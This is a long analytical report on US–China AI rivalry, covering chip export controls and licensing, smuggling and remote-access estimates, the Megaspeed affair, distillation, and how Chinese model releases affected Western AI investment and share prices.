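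Scharre thinks military competition in AI is dangerous even if "arms race" is the wrong term for it. Armies may hand more decisions to machines to keep up with an enemy that has done so, until a battle moves too fast for people to control. They may also do too little testing. During the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline, without any foreign rival, and Scharre worries that claims of an "AI arms race" will encourage the same shortcuts.

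### Countries and companies

Companies do most of the building in this race, and their motives differ from those of governments. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for a company to move too fast: it cares more about profit now than later, it would bear only part of the harm from a disaster that hurt everyone, and it wants to beat its competitors. Only the third reason depends on having a rival. American companies would still have all three reasons if every Chinese laboratory closed, because they also compete with one another.

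The number of companies also matters. The same paper cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing a fixed amount of an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams mostly meant more danger. A government that wants several national champions so it can stay ahead of a foreign rival may therefore get a faster and less careful industry at home.

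Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single player, which they admit is a simplification. An American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a quick, visible win to a policy that takes fifteen years to show results. A Chinese mayor who builds a computing centre to meet a target is not making a move against Washington. Treating the sum of such decisions as a national strategy can make k look larger than it is.

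Companies, unlike countries, also have a government above them. Scharre compares the race for speed in war with automated trading, in which software has set off sudden market crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast, and every trader has to obey them. No one can impose a halt on the United States and China, so they would have to agree to one. An American safety rule that slowed OpenAI and Google equally would not make either fall behind the other. Both could fall behind Chinese laboratories, though, and how much that should concern the US government depends on how large the winner's advantage is.

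## How the United States limits China's access to chips and models

Washington's main tool against Chinese AI since 2022 has been export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad. In September of that year Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The first AI chip controls came out three weeks later.

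The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out to deny foreign adversaries advanced computing power, and suggested using features in chips to check where they end up. It also aimed to sell American chips, models and software to any country willing to side with the United States, so that those countries would not build on a rival's technology.

These aims conflict over China, which is an adversary but would also be one of the largest customers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security opened the way to more chip sales with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule still invokes American "technological superiority", but its conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". That is a much weaker standard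 than Sullivan's, because the United States could sell China many chips and still have more.

### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exporting a data-centre chip to China generally requires a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Less powerful chips can also require one if their performance is high for their area.

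The controls cover a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China, and any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of them, even if the chips are going somewhere else. BIS restated this in 2026 after concern about shipments to Chinese AI firms' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia, according to BTW Media. The controls also apply to foreign-made chips if American technology or software went into making them, which includes TSMC's output in Taiwan.

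An exporter then applies for a licence. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses by default, so the requirement is almost a ban. Under "case-by-case review", officials judge each application on its merits. By changing the review policy, the government can therefore allow a nearly unobtainable chip to be widely sold without changing the performance threshold.

Exporters make the first check on a sale, even though they profit from it. They have to find out who their customers are and what those customers will do with the chips. BIS can put an offender on its Entity List, which cuts it off from American technology, and the Justice Department can prosecute.

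### From the 2022 controls to the H200

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. A year after the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test, so both chips became restricted. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is weak at processing but has plenty of fast memory, so it is better suited to answering users than to training models.

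In December 2024, BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says earlier rules focused too much on processors and left this memory underregulated. The 2024 controls now limit Huawei, which needs the memory for its own chips.

In its last days the Biden administration tried to control where chips went worldwide. As Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited each country in a large middle tier, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, to importing chips with a combined TPP of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s, between 2025 and 2027. The cap was meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

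The administration also changed course on sales to China itself. It required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, relented in July, and agreed in August to take 15% of the revenue. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 25%. The January rule put this into effect by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

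| Chip | Approximate TPP | Review of sales to China since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

The ceiling is just above AMD's chip and well below Nvidia's Blackwell generation. To qualify, an exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order. Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The testing also helps the government collect its share. The Constitution forbids taxing exports, but chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, and the government charges a 25% tariff when they do.

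### Many licences, few deliveries

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the government's licence records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026.

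AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, lists 150,000 approved chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together, these four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and all are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that so many chips had been shipped to such companies, and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review.

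Two details weaken that criticism. Some of the buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law. The entries in the records are also marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that there had been "very few" deliveries. Reuters has since reported that several large Chinese internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping them.

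Beijing was part of the reason for the delay, because for part of 2026 it hadn't yet approved imports of chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026. Nvidia then reportedly halted production while it waited for Chinese import approvals, and switched the capacity to newer chips for American customers. Huang said in mid-March that production for China would restart because the approvals had come through.

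There are also questions about how well sales are vetted. The committee alleges that Nvidia asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries for some sales. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune commentary, cites a *New York Times* report that Commerce had cleared H200 sales to New Matrix, a Chinese firm whose registered address was empty.

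### Smuggling

Many more restricted chips seem to have reached China without a licence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in through 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the number of H100-equivalents a chip counts as is its peak speed at 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. The measure ignores memory, so an H200 counts as one H100 even though it is better for many jobs.

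Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI puts the documented chips at about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic total of roughly 1.2 million. On these figures, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the median, a fifth at the bottom of the range and more than half at the top.

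According to the same figures, the H200 chips licensed for China would have increased the country's compute at the end of 2025 by nearly half if all of them had arrived.

Other evidence points the same way:

- **Trade records:** China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a port on the way elsewhere.
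- **Online listings:** In 2025 the think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 offers of controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.
- **Buyers and routes:** Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a report for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, used Chinese government records, trade data and company filings to trace likely purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.
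- **Power:** Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At around 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the cooling, that would be about a million chips, which is within Epoch AI's range.

Researchers have also found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). This is weak evidence of smuggling, because a company that rented Blackwells abroad would leave the same signs.

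The Chinese state may be encouraging chip smuggling. In November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, had formally made evading controls on AI technology a national priority. Chinese companies were desperate for chips and willing to pay for them, which gave smugglers reason enough to supply them, so the Fortune commentary goes too far in attributing the volume of smuggled chips to this directive. If the report is right, the directive matters mainly for the future, since an intelligence service can hide who is buying better than a trader can.

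### Renting chips abroad, and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent one in another country's data centre, an arrangement known as remote access. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asia this way. In October 2026, ServerNews' *China bypasses US sanctions through the cloud*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, put China's remote access at the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

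The Institute for Progress estimates that renting supplies a quarter of China's AI compute, according to the Fortune commentary. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, puts rented and smuggled chips together at almost half. This is closer to the other estimates than it looks, because Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips supply a third of the compute appears to leave rented chips out of the total. If renting supplies a quarter of the total, the smuggled share falls to a little over a quarter.

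BIS announced a rule on renting on 15 November 2026. In an unusual line for an agency's own press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The text itself, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect four days later and makes four main changes:

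1. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country on the list.
2. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter reports the sale.
3. Chip factories and packagers have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they are making is not a controlled AI chip. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own designs made abroad.
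4. The AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone.

The threshold for "significant" is quite low. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. That is roughly 4% of what DeepSeek had in May, when it was already short of chips. The rule therefore covers any rental large enough to matter for training a frontier model, but BIS will consider licences case by case and could still approve large rentals.

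Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can threaten to cut off their supply of new chips, but it is less clear whether it can punish them for renting out the chips they already have. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

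The rule also depends on what the exporter knows, and a chip seller may not know who will log in to a data centre two years later. The threshold applies to a single site or to "linked" sites that work as one, so a customer might stay under it by spreading its work across several unconnected sites. That would make it difficult to train a large model, but serving users would be much easier. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses videos and products for people. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains AI models, so someone would have to check which of the two a given group of chips is used for.

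The Fortune commentary identifies a more basic gap in the rule, whose licensing covers moving chips but doesn't cover renting them. Renting a Chinese company a chip in an American data centre appears to fall outside the rule because the chip never leaves the country.

The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by letting the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden have introduced a version in the Senate. The House bill doesn't require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, so a Chinese company could still rent chips through a front company. The commentary recommends that the Senate add an identity check.

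### Megaspeed and Nvidia

BIS published its rule during a scandal over Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is a cloud company registered in Singapore with deep ties to China. On 8 November 2026, Nvidia opened an investigation into its own chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a relationship with a senior Megaspeed executive. Many of the claims about the scandal are still unproven.

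| Subject | Known or reported in detail | Alleged or unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed's business | Bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies | Whether it also sent restricted chips into China, which the Justice Department is investigating as a possible crime |
| The relationship | Huang admitted to an affair with the executive | US authorities suspect the executive of spying for China |
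| Confidential information | Huang told Congress that he did not believe he had ever given her any, and that he did not believe she was a spy | Whether a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang |
| Contact with investigators | Nvidia's top lawyer asked Commerce officials about their Megaspeed inquiry, and the Justice Department later took it over | Whether the contact affected the case |

Jensen Huang lost his job as Nvidia's CEO on 12 November and got it back on 23 November (Business Standard, *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang*, 2026). CNA's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026) says that he resigned, while the Fortune commentary says that the board fired him unanimously. The board at first ruled out his return, then voted for it unanimously. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, reported that input from the US government had left the board confident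 that Huang was not a national security risk. Trump later told CNBC that he "felt very strongly" that Huang should come back. Nvidia is still investigating whether a foreign intelligence effort targeted Huang, according to Tangermann (2026) in Futurism.

Megaspeed matters more to export policy than Huang's private life does. Renting Nvidia chips to Alibaba from outside China was widely regarded as legal before November 2026, and much of Megaspeed's known business was of this kind. If investigators find that it also moved chips into China, a very large customer will have passed its supplier's checks for years. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. The November rule still relies on sellers to know what their customers are doing.

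### Access to models

The United States has much weaker controls on AI models than on chips. The AI Diffusion Rule created an export category for the weights of advanced closed models, but the November rule removed it. More general export rules can still apply, as they did when Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June 2026. But Chinese users lack official access to the leading American models mainly because the companies refuse to serve them. OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024, and Anthropic has also barred companies with majority Chinese ownership since 2025.

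Anyone who gets past those blocks can use the model for distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

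Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. Developers everywhere do use distillation, often to make small versions of their own large models, and it is not in itself illegal. The Americans object to distillation without permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their outputs to build competing models, and to the alleged use of deception to get access.

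Sources disagree about how much Chinese companies gain from distillation. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Since 2023, Chinese models have come close to the leading models without passing them. Companies that mostly copied would tend to follow this pattern, but a shortage of chips would produce it too. Developers that use distillation still need chips to train their own models and run them for customers.

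### Whether the controls work

The controls most clearly limit how much computing power China can make for itself. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is weaker. They expect Huawei to improve greatly by 2030 but not to catch up, because the controls limit its best ways of expanding.

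The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar figure in an article that argues for keeping the controls. It generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Chinese companies describe the same shortage. Liang's account to DeepSeek's investors is more convincing than most, because a founder asking for money has little reason to exaggerate how far behind the company is.

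The shortage has two causes. Controls on finished chips stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's products, while controls on chipmaking machines and memory stop Huawei from replacing them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the machine controls have kept SMIC at 7 nanometres. Epoch AI finds that they also make it more expensive for China to produce chips in the quantities that frontier models need. It lists poor software as a second obstacle and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

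Huang, by contrast, called the controls a failure in Taipei in May 2025, saying they had given Chinese chipmakers the motivation and government support to develop faster. There is good evidence that something like this happened, since Chinese suppliers have taken much of Nvidia's share of their home market and the country's foundries are expanding fast. Not all of this is due to the controls, because China's chip programme predates them. But a Chinese company that could have bought unlimited H100s would have had little reason to put up with Huawei's early chips.

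Both sides can be right, because one is talking about China's own growth and the other about its position relative to America. Under the Council on Foreign Relations' assumptions, Huawei's production rises fivefold in two years but falls by more than half as a share of Nvidia's, which implies that Nvidia's output grows about twelvefold. The controls may well have made China's chip industry bigger than it would otherwise have been, even though it is still falling further behind.

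Supporters of chip sales also argue that if Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's CUDA system, switching to Huawei will stay difficult, and their spending will fund American research instead of Chinese research. This argument might hold over a decade, but it is much less persuasive for the next few years, because Chinese demand for domestic AI chips already far exceeds supply. Sales of Nvidia's H200 therefore mostly add to China's total supply of chips and take few sales from Huawei.

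Beijing's caution about the H200 is better evidence for the dependence argument, since the Chinese government evidently takes the risk seriously. But that caution also limits what sales can achieve, because a government that makes state-funded data centres use Chinese chips isn't going to let its companies become dependent on Nvidia again, whatever Washington offers. Selling H200s to China would also reduce the United States' own supply, because the factories that make them could be making newer chips for American customers.

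After four years of controls, the best Chinese models are only a few months behind, which is the hardest fact for defenders of the controls to explain. Defenders usually reply that the United States never really enforced them. If smuggled and rented chips make up about half of China's compute, Chinese laboratories have had roughly twice as much as the rules were supposed to allow. Distillation may also have helped, and better algorithms let every developer do more with the same chips. The effect of a tightly enforced policy is therefore still unknown.

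Under the November rule, Chinese companies that rent chips abroad will start to lose access in February 2027 if BIS refuses the licences and data centres comply. This may provide some evidence of how much rented chips matter. If the estimates are right, laboratories that depend on them should release weaker or later models than those with their own supply. If they keep pace, either they are still getting the chips or Chinese developers need fewer of them than US officials think.

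## How the rivalry affects private investment in the West

Rivalry with China is probably a minor cause of the boom in AI spending, although American executives and officials often describe the spending as a way to stay ahead of China. The companies that spend the most are competing mainly with one another, and their budgets were already growing fast before any Chinese model worried them. No published study appears to have isolated China's effect on the spending, so this conclusion rests on the timing of the spending and on how investors and companies responded to Chinese advances.

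### The size of the build-out

American companies build most of the West's AI infrastructure. Moody's expects the six largest US hyperscalers to spend over $785 billion in 2026 and possibly close to $1 trillion in 2027, according to Caixin Global. They have also committed about $1.2 trillion to data-centre leases, including over $820 billion for leases that haven't started yet.

This spending has used up nearly all the companies' spare cash. Rhodium Group puts the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at $191 billion in 2025 and only $14 billion in the first half of 2026. In those six months they borrowed a net $163 billion, mainly through long-term bonds, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. At the same pace for the rest of 2026, free cash flow would fall by 85% over the year and net borrowing would more than triple.

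Suppliers are also helping to finance their own customers. In *The AI Financial Fault Line*, Cytera (2026) describes a deal in which Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power costs for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, in return for OpenAI buying its chips. Cytera warns that such deals could spread losses widely if demand fell short of expectations, and that the United States could then cut back faster than China, where the state can keep weak projects going.

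A downturn would be a good test of what drives the American boom. If customers lost interest, companies building for them would stop, but those building mainly to beat China would still have a reason to continue.

### How rivalry could raise spending

A company might spend more because it fears losing customers to Chinese competitors. This fear should be strongest at laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which charge for access to their models. The hyperscalers, which pay for most of the data centres, have less to fear because Chinese cloud providers are almost absent from the global AI market. They can even profit from Chinese models by charging for the computing needed to run them. Zhao (2025) notes in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* that businesses can use DeepSeek's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

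Governments can also use the rivalry to justify making construction easier. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which opens by describing a race for global dominance, promises faster permits for data centres and the power plants that supply them. A year later, permits were still among the main causes of delay for American developers, so the plan has probably added little to spending so far. A tax law from July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. This makes servers cheaper to own, but it also applies to other equipment, such as tractors and ovens, so Congress would have had reasons to pass it without Chinese competition.

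Rivalry with China can also be part of the pitch to investors and business clients. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) tells companies that their competitiveness is "increasingly correlated" with which country leads in AI. An investor who believes this has a reason to back American AI companies as a group. But this claim is about which companies will do well, and it isn't evidence that rivalry has made any of them spend more.

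### What export controls cost American suppliers

Export controls can lower investment by taking away sales. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, measured the damage to American companies whose Chinese customers had been put on the Commerce Department's restricted lists. It compared them with American companies of similar size in the same industries that also exported to China but had no customer on the lists.

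The suppliers' share prices fell as soon as the government announced a listing. Over the next 20 days they fell 2.5% more than expected from general market movements. That came to $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156 suppliers in the sample.

The suppliers' revenue also fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% compared with similar companies. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level. Banks reduced term loans to these suppliers and charged them higher interest. But the suppliers did not significantly cut capital spending, which suggests they still expected their long-term investments to pay off.

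The controls also affected trade that was still legal. Suppliers ended 50 to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and formed 60 to 68% fewer new ones. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* calls this a chilling effect, because a company that expects wider restrictions has reason not to start a relationship it may soon have to end. The suppliers did not make up for the lost customers within three years, at home or in allied countries.

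The Chinese companies adjusted better. They found new suppliers in China, and their existing non-American suppliers earned more revenue. The Dutch firm ASML, for example, sold them more chipmaking machines for several years before the Dutch government restricted its exports. So controls that hurt American suppliers could help European ones, at least until Europe adopted similar rules.

These findings are the best available evidence on lost sales, but they may not apply well to Nvidia today. The share-price data end in 2022, before the boom in AI chips, and the controls in the study applied to particular customers instead of whole classes of chip. A supplier in the study that lost a Chinese customer usually had no other buyer waiting. Nvidia, by contrast, has had more demand than it could meet. When H200 sales to China stalled, it reportedly made newer chips for American buyers instead, an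 option it would lose if demand fell.

The longer-term worry is that American chipmakers will spend less on research and development. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models them losing most of their sales in China and finds that the lower revenue could have this effect. The New York Fed study doesn't contradict this, because it measured capital spending, not research budgets.

### The DeepSeek shock

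The clearest case of a Chinese advance alarming Western investors was DeepSeek's R1 model, released on 20 January 2025. Share prices barely reacted until users had tried the model and analysts had studied its costs. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing its market value by about $600 billion (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*).

Investors reacted mainly to how little DeepSeek R1 seemed to cost. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists its price as $2.19 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output. OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable o1-preview. DeepSeek's reported computing costs were about $5.6 million to train the base model and $294,000 for the later stage that taught it to reason. The Stanford AI Index had estimated computing costs of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

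DeepSeek's figure for its base model left out earlier research and the experiments that tested parts of the design, and analysts doubted the company's numbers. But if those numbers were even roughly right, American companies might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed.

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares this episode with the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The table shows price changes from the first day's close to the last day's close.

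| Shares or index | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not listed | −35.1% |

The broad market fell by the same amount both times, but different stocks fell the most. In 2025 Nvidia fell sharply while two of its largest customers, Meta and Amazon, rose slightly. This suggests investors were more worried that companies would buy fewer chips than that China would defeat American AI.

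Kimi K3 was also strong, but it wasn't nearly as cheap. A standard set of tests cost 29% less to run with Kimi K3 than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Rival Chinese laboratories that sold similar models and had few other businesses lost the most.

These are raw price changes that also reflect other news. In July 2026 investors were also reacting to company results, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Nvidia's fall in January 2025 is easier to attribute to DeepSeek because it was so large and the doubts about chip demand were so specific.

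### What event studies found

In an event study, researchers try to remove the effect of general market movements by estimating how a share would normally have moved given the rest of the market, then subtracting this from its actual movement. The difference is the abnormal return. One such study, *DeepSeek R1's Breakthrough Impact on Semiconductor Markets*, found a significant negative reaction in American chip shares.

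Zhao looked at companies that use AI as well as those that supply it. Zhao sorted American companies by whether they had mentioned generative AI on their earnings calls in 2023 and 2024, and followed their shares from R1's release to 28 January. The 733 companies that had mentioned it gained about 1.2%, or roughly $200 billion, relative to those that had not. AI developers and their hardware suppliers had average abnormal returns of −4.6%.

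The gains were larger for companies that were short of money, and for those with more reason to keep their data private. This makes sense because businesses can run R1 on their own machines. Donald Trump was inaugurated the day R1 was released, which could have skewed the results. To check, Zhao instead sorted companies by how often they discussed tariffs or the election, and found no significant effect.

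Cheap Chinese models can therefore lower the value of companies that supply AI and raise the value of those that use it. Their effect on total investment is less clear. A manufacturer might spend its savings from cheaper AI on new software or equipment, but Zhao measured share prices rather than investment.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) studied 47 AI model releases and found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Among open models, whether the developer was Chinese made no meaningful difference.

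Yields may be higher because companies borrow more to invest when they can run a model themselves, which is one of several explanations Björkegren lists. The study is limited by having Chinese models from only two developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Still, it gives no sign that bond investors treat a Chinese release as the start of a national spending race.

### What American companies did next

OpenAI cut its prices twice within days of the crash and released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. Mercer, Spillard and Martin describe that release as a response to DeepSeek in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). But OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, so DeepSeek could have changed only its timing or price.

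The three American companies below did not rein in their spending in response to cheap Chinese AI. The hyperscalers were about to report their results when it appeared, and TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Quarterly Earnings Takeaways Q4 2024* records analysts asking whether they should cut back. The first two columns come from the companies' own accounts and announcements, and the last from The MSP Summit's *AI Arms Race Intensifies as Spending Increases*.

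| Company | Capex in 2024 | Plan for 2025, as of early February 2025 | Plan for 2025, later that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $53 billion | $75 billion | At least $91 billion |
| Amazon | $83 billion | About $100 billion | $125 billion |
| Meta | $39 billion | $60–65 billion | $70–72 billion |

Spending was rising sharply before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Alphabet's capex rose from about $32 billion in 2023 to $53 billion in 2024, and Meta's rose from $28 billion to $39 billion. Microsoft said on 3 January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year to June. Meta published its $60 billion construction plan on 24 January, before Nvidia's shares crashed and only four days after R1's release, too soon for the plan to have been a response to it.

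More than half of the planned increase for 2025 in the table was in place by early February, within about two weeks of the crash. DeepSeek could have influenced the later increases, but by then the companies were also struggling to meet customer demand, which the MSP Summit article gives as their reason for spending more.

The fall in Nvidia's shares didn't last either. They had recovered most of their losses by mid-February, according to the financial software company Fintool. It also quotes Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, calling the sell-off "a massive overreaction". Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled in a year, from $44 billion for the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion for the three months to April 2026.

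Taboga explains this growth partly by the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of something rises when it gets cheaper. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens when R1 came out to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%, but use of those models still grew almost fortyfold.

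Some of this growth would have happened without DeepSeek. American models improved a great deal over those eighteen months, and AI agents use far more tokens than chatbots. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, so its data probably overstates how quickly ordinary businesses are leaving American models. But it does show that cheap Chinese models can take a large share of a market without reducing American companies' sales.

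Price competition could still hurt the laboratories. Lindy, an American start-up, moved all of its AI work from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and reportedly saved several million dollars. If many larger customers did the same, Anthropic and OpenAI would have less money to spend on computing, and investors would have less reason to fund them.

So far the American industry hasn't acted as if this threat were urgent. In July 2026 Nvidia and a large group of American technology companies, including most of the country's AI laboratories, signed an open letter on the drawbacks of banning open Chinese models. Companies that feared for their survival would more likely have asked for protection, although Nvidia has its own reasons to support open models, since it sells chips to whoever runs them.

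A shortage of computing power also limits the threat. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3 because it lacked the capacity to serve them.

### Other reasons for the spending

Competition among American companies explains the build-out better than competition with China. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell cloud computing to many of the same customers, and a company that runs out of capacity loses customers to the other two. The business press also calls this domestic contest an "arms race". TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Earnings Takeaways Q1 2026* (2026) has "The $700 Billion AI Arms Race" in its title and describes hyperscalers trying to set themselves apart from one another with their own chips and models.

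TechInsights attributes the growth in capital spending to demand for training models, answering users and supplying businesses. It also says shortages, especially of memory, have forced companies to raise their spending plans. Some of the increase since 2025 therefore reflects higher component prices rather than added capacity.

Chief executives give investors similar reasons. In *Big Tech's big AI love affair*, Molla found that after Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $90 billion in one quarter, their leaders justified the expense by what AI was adding to revenue and profit. Executives have a motive to say this to shareholders, and to talk about China when they want something from Washington. But what they tell shareholders is probably better evidence of why they invest, because shareholders can sell if the promised revenue doesn't arrive.

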